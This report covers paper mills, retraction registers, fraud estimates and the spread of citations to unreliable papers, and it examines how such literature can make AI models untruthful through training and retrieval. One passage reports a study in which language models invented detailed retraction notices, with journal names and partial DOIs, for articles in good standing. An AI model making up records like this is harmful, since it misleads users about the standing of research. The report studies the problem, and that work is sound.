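# Fraudulent and Low-Quality Scientific Papers as a Threat to the Truthfulness of AI Models

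## What unreliable literature is and how it reaches a model

Unreliable scientific literature consists of papers that look like ordinary research but give readers no sound basis for belief, because someone fabricated the results, nobody reviewed the work, or the publisher has since withdrawn it. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn about science partly from published papers, and many chatbots also search for papers when a user asks a question. A chatbot can therefore repeat a fabricated result to a patient or a student in a fluent answer, with nothing to show that it came from a bad source.

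### From manuscript to retraction

Researchers submit a manuscript to a journal editor, who rejects it or sends it to reviewers, usually two or three researchers in the same field. The reviewers judge the method and reasoning and advise the editor whether to publish. They seldom see the raw data and almost never repeat the experiments. Peer review can catch a bad design or an overstated conclusion, but it assumes in good faith that everyone involved is making a genuine contribution (Richardson, Hong and colleagues, 2025, *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale*).

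After acceptance, the publisher posts the article and registers a DOI, a permanent identifier, with Crossref, a non-profit organisation of publishers. Indexes such as Web of Science and Scopus list articles from journals they have approved, and they can later drop a journal over concerns about its practices. Other authors cite the article, and universities and hospitals count papers and citations when they hire and promote. *Fake publications in biomedical science* (Sabel, Knaack and colleagues, 2025) reports, for example, that the Beijing health authorities require physicians to have a fixed number of first-author papers in indexed journals to qualify for promotion. Such rules create demand for paper mills, which are businesses that produce fabricated or low-value manuscripts or sell places on the manuscripts' author lists.

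An editor can correct a faulty published article, attach a warning to it or retract it. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) advises journals on when to do each. Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics updates retraction guidelines* gives a workflow based on COPE's advice, in which a correction is enough for a small error that leaves the conclusions standing and involves no misconduct. An expression of concern warns readers that the editor finds the doubts about an article credible but cannot yet decide what to do, or expects the investigation to take months. A retraction is the publisher's formal notice that readers should no longer rely on the article. The journal Sophia's *Article retraction* restates COPE's grounds for retraction, which include honest error, such as a miscalculation, as well as fabrication and plagiarism.

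Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* reported that COPE's 2025 revision added explicit mention of paper mills and unverifiable authorship. The guidelines ask for notices "as soon as possible" but set no deadline. In one case listed in Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads*, the publisher Elsevier was still investigating a year after plagiarism allegations and a retraction request from the author.

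### Who keeps track of retractions

Any automatic check on a paper's status depends on a few public registers. Retraction Watch, a news site about withdrawn research, has compiled a database of more than 68,000 retractions from publishers' websites, scholarly databases and readers' reports. According to Crossref's documentation for the database, *Retraction Watch*, each record includes the dates of the paper and the notice, a reason from a fixed vocabulary, and the type of notice, which can be a correction, an expression of concern or a reinstatement as well as a retraction.

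Crossref relies on publishers to send it retraction records, and many did not. Science Editor (2024) reported just under 14,000 retractions in Crossref's metadata in September 2023, against 43,000 in the Retraction Watch database. Crossref bought the database that month and made it public. OpenAlex, a free catalogue of some 465 million works, gives each work's references and citation count, as well as a single yes-or-no retraction field, which OpenAlex's *Attributes* traces to Retraction Watch.

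A yes-or-no field for retraction loses a good deal of information. Portenoy (2024), in *Retractions data update*, told OpenAlex users that about 2,300 works marked as retracted had only received corrections or expressions of concern. OpenAlex fixed that error, but a larger one remained in August 2026, when Tesseract Academy compared the registers for *Science has no Shepard's* (2026). OpenAlex marked 94.5% of retraction notices as retracted research, confusing the notice with the paper it withdraws. But of the 20,779 retracted papers that Tesseract Academy found in OpenAlex, only 22 lacked the mark.

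Crossref's publisher-supplied records and the Retraction Watch database, both now held by one organisation, overlapped by only 72%. *Analyzing the Consistency of Retraction Indexing* also found low agreement among eleven databases, after accounting for what each one covers. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (2026) reports that a substantial share of retraction notices from IEEE, a large engineering publisher, give no reason. A program that finds the word "retracted" in such a notice cannot distinguish invented data from an honest error such as using a spoiled reagent.

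### Fabricated work and honest mistakes

Fabricated work reports experiments that nobody carried out as described. Weak but honest work reports real experiments, but they may include too few patients, or the conclusions may go beyond the results. A careful reader can often see weakness in a paper's methods section. Close reading, by a person or a model, is much less effective at detecting fabrication, because a fabricated methods section may describe an excellent experiment.

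Retraction does not follow this division. In one case that Retraction Watch covered, researchers realised that a fungus had contaminated their experiments, retracted the paper and redid the study. The paper was unreliable, but its authors acted properly. Sabel and colleagues presume that about a third of the entries in the Retraction Watch database are honest mistakes. Mass retractions can also include papers by authors who had no part in a fraud, and COPE now advises editors to offer these authors a fresh review before issuing the notices.

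Fraudulent papers can stay in the record unmarked. Richardson and colleagues collected 2,213 papers that commenters on PubPeer, a website for criticism of published research, had linked to one another through duplicated images. Such duplication implies that the studies did not take place as described, yet publishers had retracted only 34.1% of the papers. Richardson (2025), in *A do-or-die moment for the scientific enterprise*, estimated that publishers will eventually retract only about one in four paper-mill products. That estimate is rough because it projects present trends from a collection of suspected papers. The 34.1% figure is firmer evidence, and it is enough to make the lack of a retraction a weak sign that a paper is sound.

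### How a paper mill works

Paper mills rarely work alone. Brokers carry their manuscripts to publishers, and some journals accept them without scrutiny. A predatory journal charges authors and falsely claims to peer-review their papers, though Orduña-Malea (2025), in *Fake scientific journals are here to stay*, warns that the line between fraud and low quality is often blurred. A hijacked journal is a counterfeit. Someone clones a legitimate journal's website, or buys its lapsed web address, and collects fees from authors who believe they are dealing with the original, so sound research can end up there by accident. Richardson and colleagues instead use "hijacked" to mean a real journal whose editorial process a mill has taken over, though "captured" would be clearer.

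Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, describe manuscripts built from a template of premade sentences in which only the specialist terms vary, so a paper about one gene and one tumour can become a paper about another pair. In a newer method, paper mills download a public dataset, run a standard analysis and let AI write the introduction and discussion, according to *AI-Generated Scientific Papers*. The numbers in such a paper may be real even if the finding is worthless.

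When there are no data, the mill invents experiments and alters or reuses figures. In the image network, papers that shared images clustered tightly by year and publisher. This pattern fits bulk production from a shared stock of images better than it fits individual authors stealing occasional figures.

The mill then sells places on the author list, often to people who have never worked together. Retraction Watch's *Buying a first author slot* describes a dataset of more than 18,000 advertisements from seven mills, with first-author places priced from $56 to $5,631. Richardson (2026) puts the median at about $800, and all the places on a five-author paper together at around $3,000. These are asking prices, and buyers may pay less.

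A paper mill's manuscripts still have to get past a journal. Editors reject most of them, according to *Journal of Global Health's Guidelines for Authors*, but some go to reviewers whom the authors suggested and who may be mill members using fictitious e-mail addresses. Other mills approach the editor directly. In 2022 a company in Guangzhou wrote to Bernhard Sabel, then editing a biomedical journal, and offered $1,000 times the journal's impact factor (a measure of how often other papers cite its recent articles) for each published article. At an impact factor of 2.36, that came to $2,360. Sabel played along, and the company said it had more than 100 manuscripts a month, promised reviewers who would treat them "more friendly", and sent 98 papers as samples.

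Some editors seem to cooperate in publishing fraudulent papers. PLOS ONE, a large open-access journal, names the editor who handled each article, which let Richardson and colleagues look for unusual patterns among 18,329 editors. They flagged 45, who had handled 1.3% of the journal's articles but 30.2% of its retracted ones. Part of that gap is expected, because editors could be flagged for handling a high number of articles that were later retracted. The selection method less easily explains why 25 of the 45 had also written papers that PLOS ONE retracted, or why one cluster of editors sent most of their own submissions to one another.

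When an index drops a journal, brokers who sell publication soon find another. ARDA, an Indian broker, advertises a list of journals in which it guarantees publication. Scopus later dropped 13 of the 39 Scopus-indexed journals on ARDA's 2020 list, and ARDA replaced them. Richardson and colleagues found that journals on such lists had published articles far from their stated subjects, including one about roasting hazelnuts in a journal on HIV care.

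Paper mills often cite their own papers, and the Guangzhou company offered to cite Sabel's journal in its other papers to raise the journal's impact factor. *Scientific fraud and dubious publication practices* also describes separate "citation mills" that charge a fee to inflate the citation counts of papers or authors. A fake paper can therefore have a respectable citation count, which is a problem for any system that treats citations as a mark of quality.

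### Training and retrieval

A paper can affect a model's answer through training or through retrieval. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model predicts each next fragment of text in an enormous corpus. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct continuation more likely. A finding that many documents repeat tends to influence the model more than one that appears once. Ordinary pretraining creates no index for tracing a claim in the finished model back to the paper it came from.

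A retraction that comes after training changes nothing in the model, so the developer would have to train it further or replace it. Even a new model with the notice in its training data may also learn from the original paper and later articles that rely on it, which together can contain far more text than the notice's few lines. In Mapping Ignorance's *Organized scientific fraud is on the rise*, Reese Richardson describes a possible loop, saying that nobody knows what will train future models, which people will then use to write more papers.

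A model without a register to consult may make up a paper's retraction status. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) tested models on articles from journals of the publisher MDPI. When given the full text of three articles whose titles began with "RETRACTED:", the models recognised the retraction in eight of nine trials. But they often invented detailed retraction notices for articles in good standing, including one with a journal name, page numbers and a partial DOI.

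When a user asks a question, a retrieval system turns it into a search, ranks the documents it finds and copies passages from the best matches into the prompt the model uses to write its answer. Before adding the passages, the system can look up each document's DOI in a register and drop or label any document that a publisher has retracted. Retraction data are free, machine-readable and updated every working day. When Crossref added the Retraction Watch records to its public interface, it told developers that tools that already read retractions would pick up the new entries immediately.

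Developers decide whether their products make this check, and the check repeats any errors in the registers. In 2023 *Nature* retracted a paper that claimed superconductivity in a lutetium compound at close to everyday conditions. Tesseract Academy found that OpenAlex marked both the paper and its retraction note as retracted. A tool that discards everything with that mark would discard the warning too, and the model might then rely on what it had learned about the claim in training. The check also misses fraud that no publisher has acted on.

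### Faithfulness and truthfulness

A retrieval system can also work exactly as designed and still produce a false answer. Its answer may be faithful, meaning that it matches the sources, without being truthful, meaning that it matches the world. For example, Andrew Wakefield's paper in *The Lancet*, which the journal retracted in 2010, suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. If a model retrieves the paper and answers that the vaccine is linked to autism, citing *The Lancet*, it has accurately summarized a real paper but made a false claim. If it writes instead that Wakefield "reported" a link, the sentence is historically accurate but still misleads a parent who asked whether the vaccine is safe.

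An answer can also be true but unfaithful to its source, as when a model disregards a fabricated paper in its prompt and answers from sound knowledge gained in training. Developers have good reason to want models to keep to the documents they are given, since this makes them invent less. Faithful answers are usually true when the literature is sound, but not when it is fabricated. A tester who only compares each sentence of an answer with the passage it cites will score an accurate summary of an invented trial as a success.

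## Surveys, audits and screening studies of how much is fraudulent

How often a model encounters a fabricated paper depends partly on how many exist. Successful fabrications look like any other paper, so researchers have no reliable count and must estimate the number indirectly. The estimate is about one paper in a thousand based on retractions, but about one in ten for cancer research based on a text classifier. Much of this gap arises because the methods count different things.

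### Admissions and audits

Richardson and colleagues cite two surveys whose results are hard to compare. In 2002, 0.2% of mid-career and 0.5% of early-career scientists funded by the US National Institutes of Health admitted that they had falsified data in the previous three years. In 2022 and 2023, 46.7% of medical residents at hospitals in southwest China reported buying or selling papers, letting others write papers for them, or writing papers for others. The second survey covered ghostwriting, which can involve real data and is probably easier to admit than inventing results. Neither figure shows what share of papers is fraudulent, because both are percentages of people, and someone who buys papers may publish far more than an honest colleague.

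Audits inspect the papers themselves. Richardson and colleagues cite a check of more than 20,000 biomedical articles from 1995 to 2014, which found that 3.8% contained inappropriately duplicated images. At least half of these, or about 2% of the sample, showed signs of deliberate manipulation. But the sample ends before most of the growth in paper mills, and an image audit cannot detect invented numbers in a table. Image audits may also be becoming less effective. The New York Times (2025) reported that Anna Abalkina, a social scientist who studies paper mills, had tested AI tools with her colleagues and found that some could already fabricate images that nobody can recognise as fake.

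Reagent audits check the materials that authors say they used. Papers about a gene normally list the short nucleotide sequences used to detect or silence it, and an auditor can look up whether each sequence matches that gene. Auditors can also check whether cell lines are correctly identified. Scancar and colleagues gathered 873 cancer papers with such problems from three earlier studies. A wrong sequence undermines a result whether or not the paper is fraudulent, so these audits help readers judge what to believe. They are less useful for estimating the amount of fraud, because honest laboratories make the same mistakes.

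### Retraction counts

Zhou, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Academic Integrity*, counted more than 49,000 retracted papers among the nearly 42 million that journals in Web of Science published from 2000 to 2024, a rate of 11.82 per 10,000. For papers published in 2022 the rate was 42.58 per 10,000, and it will probably rise because investigations are slow.

Retraction rates depend heavily on how willing publishers are to act. After Wiley bought the publisher Hindawi, it retracted nearly 11,000 suspected mill papers and shut down 19 journals, according to Scancar and colleagues. Those retractions equal about a fifth of all that Zhou and colleagues counted over 25 years. The cancer journal *Oncotarget* has been much slower to retract. Lou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The landscape of problematic papers in the field of non-coding RNA*, found that PubPeer users had commented on 353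 of the journal's 2,225 papers in that field, but that it had retracted only 16. They also inspected 100 unretracted papers with PubPeer comments from across the field, and 95 had drawn serious concerns about images, fabricated data, ethical approval or patients' consent.

Some studies count only the papers that publishers retracted as paper-mill products. *Retracted papers originating from paper mills* (Candal-Pedreira, Ross and colleagues, 2022) found 1,182 in the Retraction Watch database in June 2022, 68.7% of them from just 15 journals. Three years later, Scancar and colleagues found 5,657 in the part of the database that overlaps with PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers. These counts do not show how much of the increase came from new fraud and how much from publishers retracting older fraudulent papers.

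The "paper mill" label is also fairly loose. Retraction Watch's staff apply it when a notice mentions a paper mill or uses a euphemism such as "third party editing service", and they also draw on PubPeer and lists by volunteer investigators. Candal-Pedreira and colleagues warn that undetected mill papers may differ substantially from detected ones. That is a problem for any program trained to recognise mill papers from detected examples.

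### Screening submissions and journals

Scancar and colleagues cite reports that 2% to 46% of submitted manuscripts come from paper mills, depending on the journal. Richardson and colleagues cite publishers who estimate up to one in seven. The share among published papers should be lower, since editors reject many of these manuscripts. Mills also send the same manuscript to several journals at once, so more than one publisher may count it. The wide range across journals is plausible because mills probably return to journals that have accepted their work.

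Other studies count untrustworthy journals. *Preserving the Open Access Benefits Pioneered by the Journal of Medical Internet Research* describes a 2013 test in which a journalist sent an invented, seriously flawed article to 304 open-access journals, and 157 accepted it. The test exposed poor reviewing, but it could not show how many of the journals' other articles were unsound.

Han Zhuang, Lizheng Liang and Daniel Acuña tried to identify questionable journals automatically in a 2025 study in *Science Advances*. According to Physics World's *Artificial intelligence could help detect 'predatory' journals*, they trained a model on 12,869 journals in the Directory of Open Access Journals, a community-vetted index, and on 2,536 that the directory had removed for questionable practices. The model uses a journal's website, editorial board and authors' citation habits. It flagged 1,437 of 15,191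 open-access journals. Human experts then reviewed a subset of the flagged journals, as University of Colorado Boulder's *New AI tool identifies 1,000 'questionable' scientific journals* (2025) explains, and the researchers concluded that 345 flags were probably wrong and 1,092 were right.

The researchers estimate that the model missed about 1,780 questionable journals. That would mean it found only 38% of the total and that around 19% of the screened journals were questionable, twice the share it flagged. Acuña wants human experts to make the final decision on each journal. The Scientist's *AI Helps Flag Potentially Problematic Journals for the First Time* discloses that he has a commercial interest in the subject because he founded a company that develops research-integrity tools.

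Even a perfect list of bad journals would not give the share of bad papers. The questionable journals in this study published unusually many articles, which would push the share up, but some of those articles will report sound work. Counterfeit, or "hijacked", journals are even harder to count. Orduña-Malea reports that a public checker listed 380 of them in October 2025, and that many of their sites disappear once someone detects them.

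Richardson and colleagues downloaded about 20,600 documents from the archives of five journals in which the broker ARDA guaranteed publication. The share of articles outside a journal's stated subject ranged from 34.0% to 98.7%. Such articles are unlikely to have had competent review, although their data may be real.

### A classifier for cancer papers

Scancar and colleagues produced the largest estimate based on the text of papers. They screened the titles and abstracts of 2,647,471 original cancer papers from 1999 to 2024 for resemblance to known paper mill products. Their classifier is a retrained version of BERT, a fairly small language model. As examples of fraud, they used 2,202 retracted cancer papers that Retraction Watch had labelled as mill products.

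The researchers also needed an equal number of genuine papers. Nobody has a large verified collection of those, so they chose papers that seemed unlikely to come from paper mills. About a third came from Swedish, Finnish and Norwegian institutions, and another third from four elite journals (*Cell*, *Cancer Cell*, *Molecular Cell* and *The EMBO Journal*). Most of the rest were highly cited papers from Taiwan. The researchers removed any paper with a problem reported on PubPeer.

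The classifier scores each sentence, averages the scores and flags the paper if the average passes a threshold, which the researchers set to keep false alarms low. They held back 551 of the labelled papers for testing, and the classifier sorted 502 of them (91%) correctly. It flagged 239 of the 276 mill papers, a sensitivity of 87%, and left 263 of the 275 genuine papers unflagged, a specificity of 96%.

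A second test used 3,094 papers that image investigators had listed as suspected mill products, with 3,100 new controls. The classifier again flagged 87% of the suspected papers (sensitivity), and it correctly cleared 99% of the controls (specificity). QUT (2026), the Australian university where one of the researchers works, announced that the model "correctly identified suspicious papers 91 per cent of the time". That figure is the accuracy, which also counts correctly cleared controls, so it overstates the share of mill papers the classifier catches.

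In the full collection, the classifier flagged 261,245 papers, or 9.87%. The annual share rose from around 1% in the early 2000s to more than 15% in the early 2020s. In 2022 it exceeded 10% even in the top tenth of journals by impact factor. The classifier flagged about a fifth of papers on gastric, bone and liver cancer, but under 2% of those on epidemiology or the care of survivors. Springer Nature, Elsevier and Wiley each had around 10% of their papers flagged, and because they publish so much, together they account for more than 108,000 of the flagged papers.

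Verduci Editore had the highest share of any publisher, at 67%. Its *European Review for Medical and Pharmacological Sciences* also had the most retracted paper-mill papers of any journal in Candal-Pedreira and colleagues' count. The classifier may have been trained on the journal's retracted papers, so this agreement is weaker evidence of its accuracy.

Scancar and colleagues stress that a flag means only that a paper's title and abstract resemble those of retracted papers from paper mills, and is not a finding of fraud. Three journals are testing the classifier on new submissions, and their editors do not reject a manuscript because of a flag alone.

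### Correcting for the classifier's errors

Scancar and colleagues give a very narrow margin of error for the flagged share, from 9.83% to 9.90%. It reflects only chance variation in a collection of 2.6 million papers and leaves out the classifier's mistakes, which matter far more. The flagged papers are a mixture of mill papers that the classifier caught and genuine papers that it flagged by mistake:

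flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving this for the true share gives:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the figures from the first test, the true share is (0.0987 + 0.956 − 1) / (0.866 + 0.956 − 1), or about 6.7%. The second test gives 10.4%. Small differences in specificity change the estimate a lot because most papers are presumably genuine, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms.

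| Specificity | Where the figure comes from | True share of mill papers | Flags that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.1% | Second test | 10.4% | 8% |
| 95.6% | First test | 6.7% | 41% |
| 92.5% | Low end of the first test's margin of error | 3.0% | 74% |
| 90% | Hypothetical | 0% | 100% |

The third row allows for the small size of the first test, which included only 275 genuine papers. The classifier wrongly flagged 12 of them, and the 95% confidence interval for the share it correctly cleared runs from about 92.5% to 97.5%. At the low end of that range, the true share of paper-mill papers would match an earlier estimate, cited by Scancar and colleagues, of 3% in biology and medicine.

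If the classifier's specificity were 90%, meaning that it wrongly flagged one genuine paper in ten, it would flag about 264,700 papers in a collection of this size even if every paper were genuine. That is slightly more than the 261,245 it actually flagged, so the flags would be no evidence of fraud.

In a related calculation, the researchers assume that 10% of cancer papers come from mills and conclude that about 30% of the flags would be false. But with that share of mill papers and the accuracy from the first test, the classifier should have flagged 12.6% of the collection, and it flagged only 9.87%. Working back from 9.87% gives fewer mill papers and more false alarms, as in the table's second row.

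The tests probably overstate specificity for ordinary papers. A study in *Cell* is easy to distinguish from a mill product, but the tests included few routine, honest studies, such as a small hospital's measurement of one gene in one kind of tumour. The wording of those studies is much closer to what the mills imitate. Scancar and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of controls may have increased the difference between genuine and fabricated text.

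Still, the classifier's specificity cannot be as low as 90% everywhere. It flagged 2% of cancer papers from the United States, so its specificity on American papers was at least about 98%, even if every flag was wrong. By the same reasoning, its specificity was about 99% or better on papers from the early 2000s. If there are many false alarms, they must be concentrated in recent papers from the countries with the highest shares of flagged papers.

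If the classifier's sensitivity is overstated, the true share is higher than estimated. The classifier was trained on mill papers that had already been caught, so it may miss mills that use other templates. If it detects only 60% of all mill papers and its specificity is 99.1%, the true share is about 15%.

### Fraud or writing style

China accounts for 68% of flagged papers. The classifier flagged 36% of cancer papers with a first author at a Chinese institution, and 20% of those from Iran. However, it may have learned to recognise the English of Chinese scientists. Retracted mill papers come overwhelmingly from China (almost 97% in Candal-Pedreira and colleagues' study), and most of the controls do not, so a classifier could score well in testing by recognising national writing habits.

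Scancar and colleagues anticipated this and included genuine papers by Mandarin speakers among their controls. These were 101 papers by researchers at Chinese institutions, all from the four elite journals, and 600 of the most cited cancer papers from Taiwan. Most people in Taiwan speak Mandarin, but publishers have retracted hardly any mill papers from there. However, a much-cited paper or one in *Cell* has probably had more editing than a typical paper from a provincial hospital. The second test drew its controls only from the Nordic countries and the four elite journals, so its 99% specificity is weak evidence that the classifier rarely flags genuine papers by Chinese authors.

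The researchers also point out that 90% of the mill papers the classifier missed came from China, compared with 47% of all papers in the two tests. They argue that a classifier biased against Chinese authors would not miss so many of their papers. This argument does not work, because about 90% of the misses would be Chinese even if the classifier missed mill papers at random. Half of the test papers were controls, few of them Chinese, so roughly 90% of the mill papers must have been Chinese.

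Other evidence suggests that the classifier detects more than style. It flagged 72% of the 873 papers with suspect sequences or cell lines, although it had no information about those errors. That result would be stronger if the researchers had also screened papers that used correct reagents but were otherwise similar and came from the same countries.

Even if the classifier is heavily biased against Chinese papers, the estimated share of Chinese cancer papers that come from mills is still large. It is about 38% if specificity for Chinese papers is the same as in the first test, and about 24% if the classifier wrongly flags one in five genuine Chinese papers. Scancar and colleagues suggest manually verifying a larger and more varied set of Chinese papers, which would show which estimate is more accurate.

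### Editors, shared images and growth

Richardson and colleagues looked for signs of organisation among known problem papers. For each PLOS ONE editor, they calculated how many later-retracted papers the editor would have accepted by chance, given how many papers the editor handled each year and the journal's retraction rate that year. Twenty-two editors had accepted significantly more than that. They identified 33 with a similar test based on PubPeer comments, and these two overlapping groups make up most of the 45 editors who handled 30.2% of the journal's retracted papers. At the ten Hindawi journals with the most retracted and criticised papers, they found 53 editors with unusually many retractions.

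PLOS's head of publication ethics told Retraction Watch that the same problems affect the whole industry (*Fighting coordinated publication fraud is like 'emptying an overflowing bathtub with a spoon'*, 2025). Retractions may be concentrated among certain editors partly because a publisher that suspects an editor has reason to examine everything that editor accepted. More than half of the papers accepted by one cluster of PLOS ONE editors were retracted, with nearly identical notices. A paper-mill article accepted by an honest editor may never receive that scrutiny.

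The image-sharing network also suggests mass production. It contains 4,188 instances of duplication, and its largest connected group has 622 papers. But the researchers left out groups of fewer than 30 papers, so the network cannot be used to compare the amount of mass-produced fraud with the amount committed by individuals.

Richardson and colleagues combined investigators' lists of suspected mill papers, 32,786 in all. The number published each year doubled every 1.5 years, compared with every 3.3 years for retracted papers and every 15 years for all papers. At those rates, suspected mill papers increase tenfold in five years while the whole literature grows by about a quarter. Publishers had retracted 28.7% of the suspected papers found in OpenAlex. The forecast that only about a quarter will ever be retracted is lower than this, presumably because the number of suspected papers is growing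 faster than the number of retractions.

The 1.5-year doubling time is based on the papers that investigators have found, and they have been looking harder. Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that changes in detection could create a false trend, and that large-scale fraud may always have existed unnoticed. Growth this fast also cannot last, because mill papers would soon outnumber all published papers. In Scancar and colleagues' data, the yearly number of flagged papers rose exponentially until 2022 and then dipped slightly. They suggest that publishers may be fighting back, that mills may have switched to new templates since AI writing tools arrived, or that PubMed had not yet listed all the recent papers.

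### Estimating what nobody has found

Luís Amaral, who led the work with Richardson, has also tried to estimate how many mill papers remain undetected. The New York Times reported that his team built a statistical model that accurately predicted the rate at which suspicious papers came to light, and used it to estimate that there may be 100 times as many mill papers as they had identified.

Estimates of this kind divide the number of papers found by the share that investigators are thought to have found. The team had a list of about 30,000 papers. If those are 1% of all paper-mill papers, the total is 3 million, and if they are 5%, it is 600,000. Nobody can observe that share directly, and it probably varies a great deal, since a copied image is easier to spot than a plausible table of invented numbers. A model that predicts discoveries accurately could still be wrong about the papers that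 nobody will ever discover.

Three million papers would be about 7% of the 42 million in Zhou and colleagues' study, and more than seven times another estimate, cited by Scancar and colleagues, of 400,000 suspected mill papers over the past 20 years. The hundredfold figure is therefore possible, but much less certain than the counts of known cases. Richardson himself calls working out the exact size of the problem "a nigh-impossible task".

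### Where fraud is concentrated

Even an accurate average for all of science would be a poor guide to any particular paper, because rates vary widely by field and topic. In Zhou and colleagues' data, publishers had retracted about 0.03% of papers in physics and 0.34% in electrical engineering and computer science. Within computing, they had retracted about 9% of papers in human-computer interaction and about 35% in AI-enhanced learning, a small topic in that field.

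Richardson and colleagues tested whether some fields have higher retraction rates simply because people have looked harder at them. They compared six neighbouring topics in RNA biology, using published corrections as a rough measure of how closely scientists reread each literature. Correction rates were similar, between 1.5% and 2.5%, but retraction rates were about 0.1% for the gene-editing method CRISPR-Cas9 and peaked at around 4% for long non-coding RNAs and for microRNAs in cancer. Unequal scrutiny therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole difference, though specialists who hunt for fraud may still have concentrated on topics they already suspected.

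Lou and colleagues looked more closely at research on non-coding RNAs, molecules that cells copy from DNA but do not use as instructions for making proteins. Humans have more than 100,000 genes for them, and scientists have studied only about 2,000 extensively. Publishers had retracted 1.92% of the field's 153,943 papers, but the rate was far higher for little-studied molecules. Publishers had retracted 47 of 233 papers (20.2%) on microRNAs with at most ten papers each, and 132 of 619 (21.3%) on long non-coding RNAs with equally few. The rate was 5.7% for miR-195, a microRNA with 574 papers, and below the field's average for some of the most studied molecules.

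The numbers for obscure molecules are small, but PubPeer comments show the same pattern. Users had commented on more than a quarter of the papers about molecules with fewer than ten publications. Lou and colleagues think reviewers struggle to judge a claim when there is little earlier work to compare it with. Obscure molecules also give the mills new subjects for their templates.

In one cluster of 452 papers with very similar abstracts, 416 had osteosarcoma, a bone cancer, in the title. Image-checking software found possible duplication in 124 of 325 papers from this cluster that had no retraction or PubPeer comment. That suggests many undetected problems, but the researchers do not report how often the software flags ordinary papers, so some of the 124 could be false alarms.

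Fraud was also concentrated in certain journals and types of institution. Twenty journals published 14.4% of the papers on non-coding RNA but 57.1% of the retracted ones. Hospitals and other healthcare institutions contributed to 59.4% of the papers and 93.5% of the retracted ones. But outside China they contributed to only 20.4% of the retracted papers, so hospital research is not suspect everywhere.

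Because of these differences, a model's exposure to fraud depends on what it is asked about. A few fabricated papers may do little harm if the question concerns a well-known molecule, which may have hundreds of papers. If a molecule has only ten, publishers may already have retracted two, and the rest may include too little sound research to contradict any remaining fabrications.

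## Citation studies of how unreliable papers spread

A fabricated result can reach a model through documents that are not fraudulent themselves. Other scientists cite the paper, review articles combine its numbers with genuine data, and medical associations base guidelines on those reviews. A program that looks up such a guideline in a retraction register will find no retraction, because the publisher has retracted only the original paper. Researchers trace this spread by starting from papers they know to be bad and collecting the later documents that cite them.

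### What a citation shows

A citation shows only that one document refers to another. Researchers cite papers they build on, but also papers they dispute or mention only in passing. *Reading Between the Citations* (2026) used a language model to sort 8,260 citing statements from 127 papers. About 53% were neutral, 31% compared new results with those of the cited paper, and only 7% criticised it. The papers came from a field that routinely tests new methods against old ones, so the mix in medicine may be different. But if neutral citations are nearly as common there, a citation count greatly overstates how many researchers relied on a paper.

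### Citations after a retraction

Many authors keep citing papers after publishers retract them. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) examines a random sample of 400 papers retracted at least two years earlier. OpenAlex listed 397 of them, and for 212 of these (53%) it also listed at least one citing work published a year or more after the retraction. The one-year gap makes the test fairer because an article published a month after a retraction was probably written before the notice.

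The 397 papers received 2,210 of these late citations, a mean of 5.6 each, but the median was one. The mean is a poor guide to the typical retracted paper because one paper received 637 of the citations. Without it, the mean falls to 4.0, still well above the median because other papers were also cited far more than most. The sample is also too small to estimate the mean precisely, and the margin of error runs from 3.2 to 9.4.

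The mean is still the right figure for estimating a total. Gracia drew the sample from 52,975 retracted papers, so a mean of 5.6 implies roughly 295,000 late citations to all of them, or between 170,000 and 500,000 given the margin of error. Researchers rarely cite most papers after retraction, but they keep citing a few for years. The French medical journal Prescrire gives the example of a retracted paper from Marseille on treating covid-19 with hydroxychloroquine and azithromycin, which has nearly 3,200 citations, including those from before the retraction.

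Citing a retracted paper can be proper, for instance to explain why a review left it out. But *Reducing the residue of retractions in evidence synthesis* describes an analysis of open-access PubMed articles that found 13,000 citations made after retraction, and more than 94% of such citations in biomedicine did not mention the retraction. Gracia also had an AI model read some of the post-retraction citations. It could confirm only 24 of 32, mainly because publishers' websites blocked it, which fell short of the standard Gracia had set in advance. None of the 24 mentioned the retraction, and 15 relied on the paper's results. These are examples, not a measured rate, but they fit the larger analysis.

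### Paper-mill products in systematic reviews

In a systematic review, researchers search for all the studies on a question, under rules they set in advance, and summarise what they find. Many reviews include a meta-analysis, which combines the numbers from separate studies into one estimate. Doctors treat systematic reviews as some of the best evidence, and a model would normally be right to trust one over a single paper.

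*Citation Contamination by Paper Mill Articles in Systematic Reviews* (Tang and Cai, 2025) compared the reference lists of 200,000 life-science reviews from 2013 to 2024 with 10,409 retracted papers that the Retraction Watch database attributed to paper mills. It found citations to these papers in 512 reviews. Tang and Cai read those reviews and found that 299, or 0.15% of the total 200,000, had used a mill paper as evidence, either in a meta-analysis or to support a result. Counting all 512 reviews as affected would therefore have overstated the number by about 70%.

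Most of the affected reviews (256) used only one mill paper, but one review used 13. The yearly number of affected reviews rose from one in 2015 to 105 in 2023, then fell to 65 in 2024. The fall may only reflect the delay before publishers retract recent papers.

The affected reviews cited mill papers 385 times, and 124 of those citations (32%) came after the cited paper was retracted. Publication delays may explain some of these, since a review can take many months to get from its last literature search to publication, and only 13 of the citations came more than 500 days after the retraction. A final check for retractions before publication would still have caught most of the 124, but not the other 261, because those papers had not yet been retracted.

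The 0.15% figure is a minimum. Tang and Cai could match only papers that a publisher had retracted and that Retraction Watch had labelled as mill products. They matched by DOI, so they would have missed references without one, and download limits on Web of Science kept them from checking another 40,000 reviews. If publishers retract only one in four mill papers, as Richardson estimated, and reviewers use the other three just as often, the true share could be about 0.6%. This rough guess suggests that even a large correction would leave the great majority of reviews unaffected.

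Tang and Cai did not test whether the mill papers changed any review's conclusions, but they did trace where the most heavily affected reviews were cited. One review that had cited at least five mill papers appears in the references of a January 2023 US federal rule, which added all types of uterine cancer to the list of health conditions related to the World Trade Center attacks. The mill papers were therefore two citations away from a regulation, though this does not show that the government would have decided differently without the review.

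### How one trial shifts a pooled estimate

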